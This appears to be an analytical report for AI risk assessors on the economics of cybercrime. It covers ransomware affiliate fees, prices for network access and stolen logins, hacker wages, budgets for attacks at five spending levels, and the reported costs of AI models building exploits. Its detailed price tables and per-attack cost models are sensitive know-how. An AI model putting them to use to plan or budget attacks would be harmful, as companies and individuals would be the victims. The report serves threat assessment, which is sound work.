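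LockBit advertised a joining fee of $777. Its leader said in a March 2025 interview, quoted by the security company Searchlight Cyber, that anyone could pay this "symbolic" sum and start work within five minutes. Many affiliates may not have paid it. Gray and colleagues could trace only $9,449 of the $56,721 that LockBit would have received if everyone had paid in full. Some affiliates used Monero, a cryptocurrency that is very hard to trace, but only 10 of the 43 accounts that the database recorded as having paid in Bitcoin had a matching payment on the ledger. LockBit may have waived or postponed the fee for the others.

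LockBit boasted that these fees earned it $100,000 a month. *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak*, an analysis by another security company, Trellix, estimates that they earned it $10,000 to $11,000 over the whole period. Assessors should be equally wary of other ransomware groups' claims about their own business.

### One ransom from start to finish

The largest ransom in the leak came from a Swiss software company with annual revenue of about $10 million. Trellix's list of payments shows that the affiliate demanded $2 million, and that the company offered $1.54 million but eventually paid the full $2 million (21.1 bitcoin). LockBit received 4.22 bitcoin, about $390,000, which left the affiliate with about $1.6 million.

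Before the victim paid, the affiliate owed LockBit $777 at most. If the joining fee is *F*, the operator's share is *s* and the ransom is *R*, the affiliate pays the operator

*F* + *sR*

in total, but needs only *F* at the start. In this case *F* was about 0.2% of the total. The affiliate never had to have $390,000, because that money came from the victim.

The operator can offer these terms because it can make sure it gets its share. In most programs, victims pay the operator, which passes on the affiliate's share. LockBit's victims paid the affiliate directly, but only LockBit could supply the tool that unlocked their files, and it withheld the tool until the affiliate had sent LockBit's 20% commission. Gray and colleagues found that affiliates usually sent the commission within a day of the ransom payment.

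The fee is very weak evidence of an affiliate's budget, since a student with $1,000 and a gang with $1 million would both pay $777. The commission doesn't show the budget either, because it depends on what the victim paid.

An attacker with more money could buy ransomware outright. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, found a seller asking $50,000 to transfer a ransomware program's source code to a single buyer. An affiliate who gives the operator 20% of each ransom would pay $50,000 on ransoms totalling $250,000, so buying is cheaper only above that amount. The LockBit affiliate who collected the most ransoms during the period covered by the leak received eight, worth about $245,000 in total, and would not quite have broken even. Only the affiliate who received the $2 million would clearly have saved money. A buyer would also have to run the servers and the negotiation site without an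 operator's help.

Most affiliates earned nothing. Trellix's list shows payments to 10 of the 75 accounts in the database, with a median ransom of about $14,000. The operator's revenue depended heavily on the one big payment. Without it, commissions would have averaged roughly $1,000 per account, not much more than the joining fee.

These results date from after a police operation weakened LockBit in February 2024. Gray and colleagues confirmed 118 victims, of whom only 18 paid a ransom. Before the operation, more than half of LockBit's victims had paid. *Inside LockBit* (2025), another analysis of the leak, cites an estimate by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis that the operation cut LockBit's revenue by almost 80%.

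Other records of payments show larger ransoms. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, counted more than $2.1 billion in payments across 4,194 incidents from 2022 to 2024, based on reports filed under US banking law. That averages about $500,000 per incident, though a few huge ransoms can greatly raise an average. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's median for 2025 as $59,565, up from $12,738 the year before. An assessor who used LockBit's figures for a typical affiliate would probably underestimate how quickly successful attackers can build up money for later attacks.

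Skill may be a bigger barrier than the fee. LockBit's leader said affiliates who proved they were experienced intruders would get a more advanced version of the site. Trellix doubts the two versions differed much, because affiliates LockBit had verified were working on valuable targets through the basic one. Either way, an affiliate had to break into the victim's network or buy access from someone who had.

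### Access to breached networks

Sellers of network access usually advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue without naming the company. The security company Cyberint collected such adverts from four forums for its *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025). In 2023 the median asking price was $1,000 and the average was $1,979. In 2024, 58% of adverts were priced below $1,000, but the average rose slightly because the share at $10,000 or more grew from 4% to 7%.

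Other collections give very different averages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports results from Rapid7, another security company, which looked at three forums in the second half of 2024. Rapid7 looked at five forums a year later for *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026). *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026) gives a 2025 average from Chainalysis's report, and The Record gives a 2026 average from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm.

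| Period | Who reports it | Average asking price | More detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cyberint | $1,979 | Median $1,000 |
| 2024 | Cyberint | $2,047 | 58% under $1,000 |
| July–December 2024 | Infosecurity Magazine, from Rapid7 | About $2,700 | 39% between $500 and $1,000 |
| 2025 | Chapman, from Chainalysis | About $671 | – |
| July–December 2025 | Rapid7 | $113,275 | Average of almost $6,400 on one of the two busiest forums |
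| 2026 | The Record, from Darkweb IQ | $439 | – |

Rapid7 says that extremely high prices on one of the two forums it had added had a large effect on the $113,275 average, so the roughly fortyfold increase in a year may not reflect a general rise in prices.

Actual payments to access brokers also show that the average advertised price can't be a normal sale price. Rapid7 found 530 adverts in those six months. If every one had sold at the average price, buyers would have spent about $60 million. Chainalysis traced only about $14 million in payments to access brokers in the whole of 2025. It expects that figure to grow as it identifies more of the brokers' accounts, but the increase probably won't be enough to close the gap.

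The cheap adverts don't account for most of the money Chainalysis traced either. ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) counted about 1,950 adverts for network access in 2025. At $671 each, they would have brought in about $1.3 million, less than a tenth of Chainalysis's figure. The two companies may have looked at different forums, and a broker can sell many logins through one advert, but buyers probably spent most of their money on more expensive access or in deals that researchers never saw.

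ZeroFox gives these asking prices by level of access:

| What the buyer gets | Asking price |
|---|---|
| A remote login to the company's network with few privileges | $100–2,000 |
| An ordinary employee's network account | $500–5,000 |
| Administrator rights on one machine | $1,000–10,000 |
| Administrator rights over the company's whole Windows network | About $8,167 on average |
| Access to a large or critical organisation | $50,000–100,000 or more |

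Administrator rights over a network cost more than an ordinary account because the buyer can deploy ransomware quickly. Someone who buys an ordinary account must first gain those rights, which takes skill and risks detection. An AI risk assessor can use the price difference to estimate roughly what that work is worth, perhaps several thousand dollars per network. The estimate is rough because brokers may be more likely to sell administrator rights for larger companies, where access would sell for more anyway.

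According to ZeroFox, the victim's revenue affects the price of network access most, because it indicates how large a ransom the victim could pay. Access to companies in North America, Western Europe and Australia also costs more. *Вход в корпоративную сеть — от $100* (Antipov, 2026) reports similar findings from Positive Technologies. Most access on offer costs $100 to $10,000, but asking prices reach $1 million for financial organisations and $1.5 million for government bodies.

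A victim's revenue doesn't predict the asking price very well. On one forum that Rapid7 tracked, the average victim's claimed revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million in a year, while the average asking price rose sixfold. On another, revenue rose slightly and the price halved. The revenue figures may also be wrong, since sellers look them up online.

These averages are probably too high for small companies. Antipov notes that brokers tend to sell access to small organisations in bundles, which are less likely to appear in the statistics as separate sales. An assessor modelling attacks on a dental practice or a local shop should therefore not assume that access costs $1,000.

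ZeroFox found that the average price of basic access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to less than $500 by early 2026, close to Darkweb IQ's figures. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access that buyers can't do much with. If so, the lower price has helped attackers with small budgets less than the size of the drop suggests.

Cheap access can pay for itself even if most purchases fail. In the LockBit leak, the average confirmed victim brought the affiliate about $16,600 after commission, or about $3,100 excluding the $2 million ransom. Ignoring other costs, an affiliate who pays $500 for each login breaks even at the lower figure if one purchase in six leads to a successful ransomware attack. An affiliate who pays $8,167 each time would need nearly half the purchases to succeed, even at the higher figure. Many affiliates with the skill to do more of the work themselves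 would therefore do better to buy cheap access.

Public prices also cover less of the market than they used to. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that access brokers' listings fell from about 620 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 370 in the first quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same time, extortion gangs went from claiming about 573 victims a month in 2025 to 718 in 2026. ZeroFox's researchers think brokers moved to private channels after police seized several forums. They expect the most valuable access to keep changing hands through private relationships, like the prearranged handovers that Mandiant inferred.

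### Stolen logins, malware and phishing kits

Network access costs far more than the stolen logins that brokers often start with. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) describes a seller offering logins collected by password-stealing malware for $0.30 to $2 each. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2025* (2025), a study of adverts mostly concerning Russian targets, found hacked corporate accounts on sale from $10.

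A buyer can also get everything the malware collected from one infected computer. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found asking prices of $1 to $20 per device on one market, and estimated that

price = $6.26 + $0.05 × number of services

where "services" are the websites and other services for which the victim's login had been stolen. A computer with 100 of them would cost about $11.26. The victim's country made no difference, although it matters a great deal for network access. Presumably these sellers hadn't checked whether any of the logins opened a company's network.

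Much of an access broker's markup pays for that checking. Suppose a broker buys 1,000 logins at $1 each and finds three that open company networks. Selling those three for $500 each would bring in $1,500, a $500 profit. A model that could sort and test logins cheaply would therefore threaten the broker's business more than one that wrote exploits. It might also lower the price of basic access further, but each buyer could save at most the few hundred dollars that access costs now.

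Attackers who would rather steal passwords themselves can rent malware to do it. TechRepublic's *What It Costs to Hire a Hacker on the Dark Web* puts a malware subscription at about $1,024 a year or less, depending on features and support, or at most about $85 a month. This is an asking price reported in the trade press for malware in general, so a good password stealer may cost more.

Phishing kits supply fake login pages, and some can also get around multifactor authentication. ThreatCluster reports that one such service charged $120 for 10 days or $350 a month before Microsoft and Europol disrupted it in March 2026. The monthly price is close to the $400 that RAND gave for a similar service in 2024. The 10-day option lets an attacker with little money start for $120. The customer still has to choose targets, send the messages and make use of the stolen accounts.

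A model that could build a fake login page from scratch would save its user at most a few hundred dollars a month in subscription fees. The cost of writing convincing messages to hundreds of employees is separate and depends on wages.

### Wages, hired hackers and bribes

Internal chats from the ransomware group Conti, leaked in 2022, show that many ordinary members earned about $1,000 to $2,000 a month. A member earning $1,500 a month cost the group about $70 per working day. The chats are much better evidence than job adverts because they record what the group paid its own staff. These salaries understate the full cost of labour, because Conti also paid commission and had to find and manage its workers.

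Only an employer that workers trust to pay them can hire at wages like these. Someone who wants a single break-in has to hire a stranger. The best test of that market is *Hack for Hire* (2019) by Ariana Mirian and colleagues. The researchers posed as customers and approached 27 English-, Russian- and Chinese-language services that offered to break into email accounts. They invented victims with realistic online lives and, with Google's help, monitored the victims' Gmail accounts.

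Only five of the 27 services mounted an attack. They charged roughly $100 to $500 per account and mostly used phishing messages tailored to the victim, some of which could get past text-message two-factor authentication. The other services didn't reply, turned the job down or were scams. A customer choosing at random would have needed to approach about five services to find one that would attempt the job.

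This fits the argument that open criminal markets are full of worthless goods, but it also shows that a patient buyer with $500 could find a hacker who delivered. In the seven years since the study, email providers have strengthened their defences and phishing kits have made the attacks easier, so the current price could be higher or lower.

The Chinese company i-Soon, which hacked for the country's security services, is at the other end of the market. US prosecutors said in court papers made public in 2025 that i-Soon charged those services between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the same range, but attributes it to i-Soon's leaked documents from 2024. It also lists a $55,000 contract for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry.

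A state customer agreed to pay these prices, so they are stronger evidence than a criminal's advert, but most attackers couldn't hire i-Soon at any price. The targets probably explain much of the gap between $500 and $75,000. Chinese intelligence wanted the email of particular dissidents, officials and organisations, some of whom expected to be hacked. The company also charged only for inboxes it got into, so the price had to cover its failures. If an attempt costs $5,000 and one in five succeeds, the hacker needs $25,000 per success to break even.

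An attacker can also pay someone who already has access. TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* reports that the intelligence company Flashpoint counted 12,653 posts about insider access in the year to July 2026. In about three-quarters of them, insiders were offering to sell access. The count doesn't measure how many posts led to a deal or what buyers paid.

Publicly known bribe offers vary widely. In a 2020 US criminal case, prosecutors said a Russian man had offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee reported the offer to the FBI. In 2025, criminals offered a BBC reporter 15% of any ransom, later raised to 25%, for access to the broadcaster's systems. As in a ransomware program, most of that payment would have come from the victim.

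Both targets refused, so these sums are only offers, and nobody knows whether a smaller one would have tempted someone else. Offering a share of the ransom creates the same difficulty for an assessor as LockBit's commission, because an attacker with very little money can promise an insider a large sum, provided the insider believes the promise.

Lawful security testers can do much of the same work as hired hackers, so their rates give a rough upper limit on what skilled labour should cost. Google DeepMind's researchers assumed that an expert costs $500,000 a year, which is about $2,000 per working day, nearly 30 times the Conti figure. Antipov reports a lower price from Russia, where companies can pay outside hackers to test whether an attack could cause them unacceptable harm. The median cost of taking part in 2025 was 1 million roubles, or roughly $12,000.

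The limit isn't strict, because a lawful tester has the client's permission and often its cooperation, while a criminal may charge extra for the risk of prison. But i-Soon's prices are consistent with it. At $2,000 a day, $10,000 would pay for five days of expert work and $75,000 for about seven and a half weeks, which seems plausible for a well-defended inbox. An assessor with no price for a targeted break-in could therefore estimate the expert days it would take, including failed attempts, and multiply by $2,000 for a high figure and $70 for a low one.

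## What budgets from $1,000 to $10 million buy

An attacker who buys access to a company's network for $500 still needs ransomware, servers and people. Deloitte and Positive Technologies have both estimated the total cost of mounting an attack, and their figures for ransomware attacks differ by a factor of about 20.

### Adding up the parts of an attack

Deloitte's *Black-market ecosystem* (2018) estimates the monthly costs of eight criminal businesses. Deloitte priced the most common criminal tools and services using adverts from January 2017 onwards, choosing popular sellers with credible reputations and clear prices. It then decided what each business needs and added up the costs. A ransomware campaign averaged $1,044 a month, with estimates ranging from $391 to $2,625. Phishing for passwords averaged $494, and a campaign using several kinds of malware averaged $1,691.

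Deloitte didn't count labour or the cost of turning stolen money into usable cash. It also left out the VPNs that criminals use to hide their location, because nearly every criminal business needs them. It spread one-off purchases over a year, so a $1,500 ransomware program counts as $125 a month, although the buyer has to pay the full $1,500 upfront.

Positive Technologies has published several estimates, each for a different kind of attack. In *The criminal cyberservices market* (2018), the company analysed more than 10,000 adverts and estimated that the cheapest targeted attack on an organisation cost $4,500, including a hired expert, rented infrastructure and tools.

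Positive Technologies' *Hack at all cost* examined the tools of 29 hacking groups and searched 190 criminal sites for the prices of similar ones. It estimated that a set of tools for robbing banks starts at about $55,000, and that servers and other running expenses add about $1,000. One gang that stole $930,000 from a Russian bank in 2018 had tools worth at least $66,000. The gang probably spent much more on getting the cash out, because the people who do that work charge 15–50% of the stolen money, or $140,000 to $465,000 in this case. For a group with 26 malware families of its own, the report estimated development costs of more than $500,000, based on the cheapest advert found for custom malware. None of these totals includes the attackers' own labour.

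The company's estimate for ransomware comes from a later study of adverts from 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. According to TahawulTech's *Positive Technologies study reveals successful cyberattacks net 5x profits*, a novice needs at least $20,000. This pays for servers, malware and break-in tools, and can also cover expert advice and access to a victim's network. The median prices of ransomware and the supporting malware, plus $1,000 for access, total less than $10,000, so more than half of the $20,000 presumably goes on the other items.

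Much of the gap between $1,044 and $20,000 is probably due to ransomware's shift from individuals towards companies. In 2018, Positive Technologies found that ransomware cost $270 on average and that a typical ransom was $200 to $500, which suggests many victims were individuals. By 2024 the median price of ransomware was $7,500, and gangs were extorting companies. Deloitte's total is also a monthly running cost, whereas the $20,000 is what a beginner needs to get started. Deloitte's figure is therefore unsuitable for estimating the budget of a modern attack on a company.

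The $20,000 fits other evidence fairly well. Coveware's *Law enforcement doxxing raises risk profile for threat actors* (2024) reports that profit margins in cyber extortion could easily approach or exceed 90%, and that the median ransom payment in the third quarter of 2024 was $200,000. A 90% margin on that payment would leave $20,000 for costs. But the 90% figure comes from an older analysis, and Coveware thinks better security has raised attackers' costs since then.

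Positive Technologies estimated the net profit from a successful attack at $100,000 to $130,000, which doesn't account for failed attacks. If every attempt costs $20,000, a successful attack brings in $120,000 to $150,000 before costs, and a gang needs about 13% to 17% of its attempts to succeed to break even. Gangs that reuse their tools can break even with a lower success rate.

### Five budgets

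The table gives the author's own estimates, based on the prices in the previous two sections and the studies above. Each estimate is for an attacker who starts with nothing, pays cash for everything and spends the whole budget on one operation.

| Budget | Within reach | Kinds of target | Out of reach | Missing besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Stolen logins, a rented phishing kit, or basic access to one small company | Individuals and small organisations with weak passwords | Administrator rights over a company's whole network; most exploits | The skill to turn a login into control of a network |
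| $10,000 | Administrator rights over one smaller company's network, or many basic logins; exploits for known flaws | Small and mid-sized companies and some large ones, picked from what is on sale | Credible zero-days; ransomware programs that want a large deposit | A criminal reputation; people to negotiate and launder money |
| $100,000 | Access to an especially valuable company, or a shared copy of a zero-day for network equipment; a small team | Large companies picked from what is on sale; one chosen company with ordinary defences | Exclusive rights to most zero-days; browser and phone exploit chains | Staff the attacker can trust; honest sellers |
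| $1 million | Several zero-days for business software; ten people for a year at criminal wages | Many companies at once, or one well-defended company | Current phone exploit chains; most desktop browser chains | Contacts with brokers; a team used to working together |
| $10 million | One zero-click phone chain, or a few that need the owner to tap a link | Particular people's up-to-date phones; several well-defended organisations | Chains for every common device, kept working for years | Status as a government customer; legal cover; intelligence staff |

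The phone chains in the bottom row quickly use up a budget. After one broker's 15% commission, a $5–7 million zero-click iPhone chain costs the final buyer $5.9–8.2 million. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) lists offers of $2–3.5 million for phone chains that need one tap, so $10 million would buy two to four of those. It also gives Crowdfense's total budget for buying exploits as $30 million, which would cover only four to six zero-click iPhone chains at Crowdfense's own prices. Even a rich customer may therefore find few in stock.

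Some advertised prices would put zero-days within reach of much poorer attackers. The security company SOCRadar gives average forum prices of $2,000 for cheap zero-days, $10,000 for mid-range ones and $200,000 for premium ones. The table leaves out the two lower tiers because Deloitte judged that perhaps half or more of the zero-day adverts on criminal forums weren't credible, and the cheapest offers are the most doubtful. According to the presentation published by Virus Bulletin, buyers can't try an exploit before paying. The presentation also quoted a seller who refused to help unskilled customers break into networks, so a buyer with enough money may still be unable to use a genuine exploit.

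An attacker turned away by a legitimate seller may be able to buy the same tool on the black market at a higher price. Positive Technologies found that a security-testing program officially priced at $3,500 a year cost $30,000 to $40,000 there, because its maker screens customers. An attacker with $10,000 therefore couldn't afford the black-market price, despite having enough for the official one.

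Goods also move into lower-budget rows as they age and their prices fall. A tool for exploiting one Microsoft Office flaw cost $10,000 in 2017 and $400 about two years later. Network access has become cheaper too, and Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) reports that Chainalysis links the fall partly to AI-assisted tools. The $1,000 row may therefore already reflect some of AI's effect.

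### The $100,000 budget in detail

Suppose a gang of three has $100,000 and wants to extort a large company, and doesn't mind which one. The members expect to spend a month on each attempt. The author's estimates of what one attempt costs are:

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Access | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Tools | $2,000 | $25,000 |
| Labour | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| Infrastructure | $1,000 | $2,000 |
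| **Total** | **$9,500** | **$86,000** |
| **Total if half of access and tool purchases fail** | **$13,500** | **$161,000** |

The access prices come from older figures in B2B Cyber Security's *Dark Web*, which reports that access to a large company typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, and about $50,000 for one with $465 million in sales. In the low case, the cost of tools is LockBit's $777 joining fee plus about $1,000 of supporting malware, rounded up. In the high case, it is the $5,000 contribution that TahawulTech reports for joining a ransomware program plus $20,000 for software that hides malware, the highest price the security company Kaspersky saw in 2024.

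The low case puts labour at $1,500 a month per person, which is what Conti paid. The high case uses the $3,000 wage that Positive Technologies found in adverts for skilled hackers in 2018, assuming that this wage was monthly. For infrastructure, the low case uses the bank estimate of $1,000, and the high case uses the top of Deloitte's price ranges.

Labour is almost half of the total in the low case but only a tenth in the high case, where access is more than half. If the gang had to pay its members what lawful security testers earn, about $2,000 a day, a month's work by three people would cost $126,000, which is more than the gang could afford in either case.

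With $100,000, the gang can make ten attempts in the low case and one in the high case. It could also replace bought access with a shared copy of a firewall zero-day, at the $30,000 to $59,000 estimated earlier. An attempt would then cost $37,500 to $95,000, still within budget, and the gang could use the same exploit against other companies.

Now suppose that half of the gang's purchases are fake or don't work. If a fraction *f* of purchases fail, the gang has to buy each item 1/(1 − *f*) times on average, so the expected cost of an attempt is

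labour + infrastructure + (access + tools)/(1 − *f*)

If *f* is one half, the gang pays for access and tools twice on average. The low-case cost rises to $13,500, so the gang can make seven attempts instead of ten. At the 6.4% success rate that SaferAI's study assumed for attacks on small companies, the gang's chance of at least one success falls from 48% to 37%.

The high case rises to $161,000, well above the budget. The gang's purchases could still work the first time, but after one failed $50,000 purchase it can't pay for both a replacement and the tools. If access and tools each have an even chance of working, the gang has a one in four chance of being able to attack. Fraud therefore hurts attackers who make a few expensive purchases more than those who make many cheap ones.

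A failure rate of one half is probably too pessimistic for access and ordinary tools, because Deloitte's judgement was about zero-days, and escrow protects some buyers. But Deloitte and Positive Technologies both tried to keep scams out of their samples, so their totals include almost no losses to fraud. The true cost is probably between those totals and the cost if half of purchases failed.

### Where market prices would draw RAND's lines

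Four of RAND's five budgets match rows in the table, but RAND has no level at $100,000. The match is reasonable at $1,000, since LockBit's fee plus access at the recent average price of $439 comes to $1,216, slightly more than an OC1 attacker has. Lack of skill and time limits this attacker more than lack of money does.

Whether $10,000 is enough for ransomware depends on who does the work. At Positive Technologies' estimate of $20,000, ransomware would exceed an OC2 attacker's budget, but that figure is for a beginner. RAND's OC2 attacker is a capable professional who already has some infrastructure. Without labour, the low case costs $5,000, which an OC2 attacker can easily afford.

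In the author's judgement, an assessment based on market prices should add a level at $100,000, between RAND's OC2 and OC3. A shared copy of a zero-day for network equipment, the tools for robbing a bank and access to an especially valuable company can each cost between $30,000 and $100,000. The bank gang's $66,000 of tools and four months' wages for ten people would together cost about $126,000, an eighth of the OC3 budget. An assessor who tests only OC2 and OC3 will miss the point at which attackers can afford these attacks.

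Phone exploit chains cost more than $1 million and less than $10 million, which supports RAND's line between OC3 and OC4. But OC4 attackers are mostly states, which can spread the price over many operations. Most of what makes an OC5 attacker dangerous isn't for sale, and OC5's $1 billion budget is more than 30 times what Crowdfense had for buying exploits.

### Counting shared proceeds

These totals exclude the ransomware operator's share of the ransom. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a median payment of $769,000, and a 20% share of that is about $154,000. Including it raises the cost of the low case from $9,500 to about $163,000, or 17 times the gang's initial spending. With Chainalysis's median of $59,565 for 2025, the operator's share is about $12,000 and the total about $21,000.

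An attacker can afford an attack if it can cover the initial spending, but the attack is profitable only if it brings in more than the total spending. Confusing the two amounts could make it seem that a gang with $10,000 needs a budget of more than $150,000.

Sharing proceeds with the workers also lowers the initial cost. If the gang's three members work for part of the ransom instead of wages, each attempt costs $5,000 in the low case, and $100,000 pays for 20 attempts. At one attempt a month, though, they could make only 12 in a year.

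### Counting a year of attacks

RAND's budgets are for single operations, but a gang's income and costs are easier to estimate by the year. A gang that spends $100,000 a year on monthly attacks has about $8,300 for each, less than RAND's OC2 budget. If it spends the full $100,000 on one attack, it belongs in the $100,000 row and can buy a zero-day. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the attacker plans to attack as well as how much money it has.

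The gang's chance of at least one success also depends on how many attempts it makes in the period, rising from 6.4% for one to 48% for ten. A first ransom equal to the median payment reported by Chainalysis would add almost $48,000 to the gang's budget after the operator took 20%, enough for five more attempts in the low case.

The difference is even larger for states. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the most cyber-capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At RAND's maximum of $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, as much as RAND allows for a single OC5 operation.

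## Whether AI now makes exploits more cheaply than the market sells them

In August 2026 a security company spent about $40,000 on AI to build an exploit chain for the Chrome browser. One broker offers up to $1.5 million for such a chain. Other published AI costs are much lower, down to $4 for finding a flaw, but most are for things brokers don't buy, and they leave out much of what an attacker would have to pay for.

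With those omitted costs included, the cost of using AI to make exploits for website software and desktop browsers still looks much lower than broker prices. For n-days the saving is small and may be zero. Nobody seems to have published what it costs to make a remote exploit chain for a phone with AI.

### Lucky runs and whole searches

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. They ran it about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The best result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would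 succeed.

An attacker has to pay for the failed runs too. At $20 a run and one success in 1,000 runs, the average cost of a success is $20,000, or 400 times the cost of the successful run. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single success. If every run had the same chance of success, a 95% confidence interval for the true average would be about $3,600 to $790,000. However, the search also found several dozen other flaws, so an attacker who could use some of them would get more for the money.

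Failed attempts add much less to the cost of an exploit when most attempts succeed. In another test, the researchers gave the model 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. The two exploits the researchers described in detail cost less than $1,000 and less than $2,000. They chose these two to show the model's abilities, but at that success rate, including similarly priced failed attempts would at most double the cost per working exploit.

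The lowest figure comes from Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, which tested seven publicly available models on a real zero-day in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An older model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.

The testers knew that V8 contained a serious flaw. An attacker without that knowledge would also pay to search software that has no serious flaws. The test also measured only the cost of finding the flaw, and turning it into an exploit costs extra. Xint sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if companies think attackers can find them cheaply. The tenfold fall in price over two months is more informative than either price because the target stayed the same, though one flaw is a small sample.

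### Exploits for known flaws

The most useful cost figure for n-days comes from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026). They chose 21 Windows flaws from January and February 2026 and gave Mythos Preview what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the old and new versions of the software and Microsoft's short public description. The model had three tries at each flaw on a machine running the vulnerable version.

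It crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws for about $2,200. It turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These cost $15,700 in all, or about $2,000 each. If the $15,700 excludes the $2,200 spent on the crashes, the average rises to about $2,240.

Unlike the $50 OpenBSD figure, this average appears to include the cost of failed attempts. It applies to an attacker who could use an exploit for any of the 21 flaws. An attacker who needed an exploit for one particular flaw would spend about $750 on average and have a 38% chance of getting one that worked.

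Allodi's average of roughly $3,000 is the closer comparison, because it comes from a criminal market that sold mostly n-days. The $95,000 that Hacking Team paid for a Windows exploit in 2014 isn't comparable, because it bought an exclusive zero-day. AI saves about a third of Allodi's average, which isn't much when the market prices are at least nine years old and cover many kinds of exploit.

AI isn't obviously cheaper than low-paid labour either. A hacker earning $30,000 a year would cost about $1,800 per exploit at RAND's median of 22 days each, but would need 176 days to write eight. The model finished all eight before Microsoft's automatic update service would have delivered the patches to any of the ordinary devices it manages. AI's advantage here is mostly speed, which a price comparison doesn't measure.

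Anthropic's Firefox results are more striking but less informative about cost. Carlini and colleagues repeated an experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two exploits. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. This figure counts successful attempts rather than distinct exploits that someone could sell, and the test environment still lacked the browser's sandbox.

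In the June study, Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 18 patched Firefox flaws in roughly 12 hours. The exploits ran against Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

### Results that match something brokers buy

In July 2026 a researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress sites without logging in. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) puts the cost at $25, and Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the work took just over ten hours. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for the same kind of exploit, and a forum seller asked $105,000 for one in May.

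The $25 figure also comes from a search that succeeded, and other people may have tried similar searches and found nothing. But if only one search in 1,000 worked, the average cost per success would be $25,000, still a twentieth of Crowdfense's offer.

The $40,000 Chrome chain is an equally close match. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the security company XBOW combined three zero-days so that loading a web page was enough to run an attacker's code on a Windows computer. One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain in six days by directing AI agents running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Google fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a Chrome exploit.

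A well-paid security expert costs $2,000 a day, so six days of Dolan-Gavitt's time add $12,000, for a total of $52,000. XBOW had also spent two months on its first Chrome chain, and the experience presumably helped with the second. If four people worked on the first chain at $500,000 a year each, their wages came to about $333,000. Adding these wages to the cost of the second chain brings it to $385,000, not counting the AI charges for the first. This is still about a quarter of what Crowdfense offers.

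Dolan-Gavitt estimated that a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain before AI. At the same salaries, that would have cost $1 million to $1.5 million, close to Crowdfense's offer. The offer may therefore have been a reasonable guide to production cost before these models existed, but may be a bad one now. However, it is a maximum price, and the only known payment for this chain is Google's $250,000.

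| What AI produced | Reported AI cost | Nearest price | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to crash OpenBSD machines | Under $20,000 for the whole search | – | None; a crash doesn't let an attacker in |
| Full control of a Windows machine from an ordinary account (n-day) | About $2,000 | Roughly $3,000, average asking price for mostly n-day exploits | Fair, but the prices are old |
| Takeover of WordPress sites (zero-day) | $25 for the successful search | $500,000, broker's offer | Close |
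| Chrome chain on Windows (zero-days) | $40,000 | $1.5 million, broker's offer | Close |
| Remote takeover of an up-to-date iPhone | None published | $5–7 million, broker's offer | – |

Anthropic's newer results come closer to the bottom row but don't reach it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes five exploits that an internal model built, including a full Chrome chain on a Mac. One exploit copies photos and other data from a locked Android phone, but only if the attacker has the phone and connects to it by USB. That makes it more like the passcode tool the FBI bought for $900,000 than like a remote chain.

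Anthropic said that people had little involvement, but it did not specify what they did at each step or report any costs. The results do show that a failure to produce an exploit can become outdated within months. In April, several thousand scans of Linux with Mythos Preview failed to produce an exploit that worked over a network. By October the newer model had built one, though it works only on servers that use a particular networking feature.

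### What the AI bill leaves out

Wages can exceed the AI charges. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes an April 2026 test in which the security company Hacktron spent $2,283 on AI and a researcher guided the model for about 20 hours. At $2,000 for an eight-hour day, those hours were worth $5,000. The exploit worked against an outdated version of Chrome's software, and Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* explains that the researcher gave the model a patched flaw and a publicly disclosed way around one of Chrome's defences.

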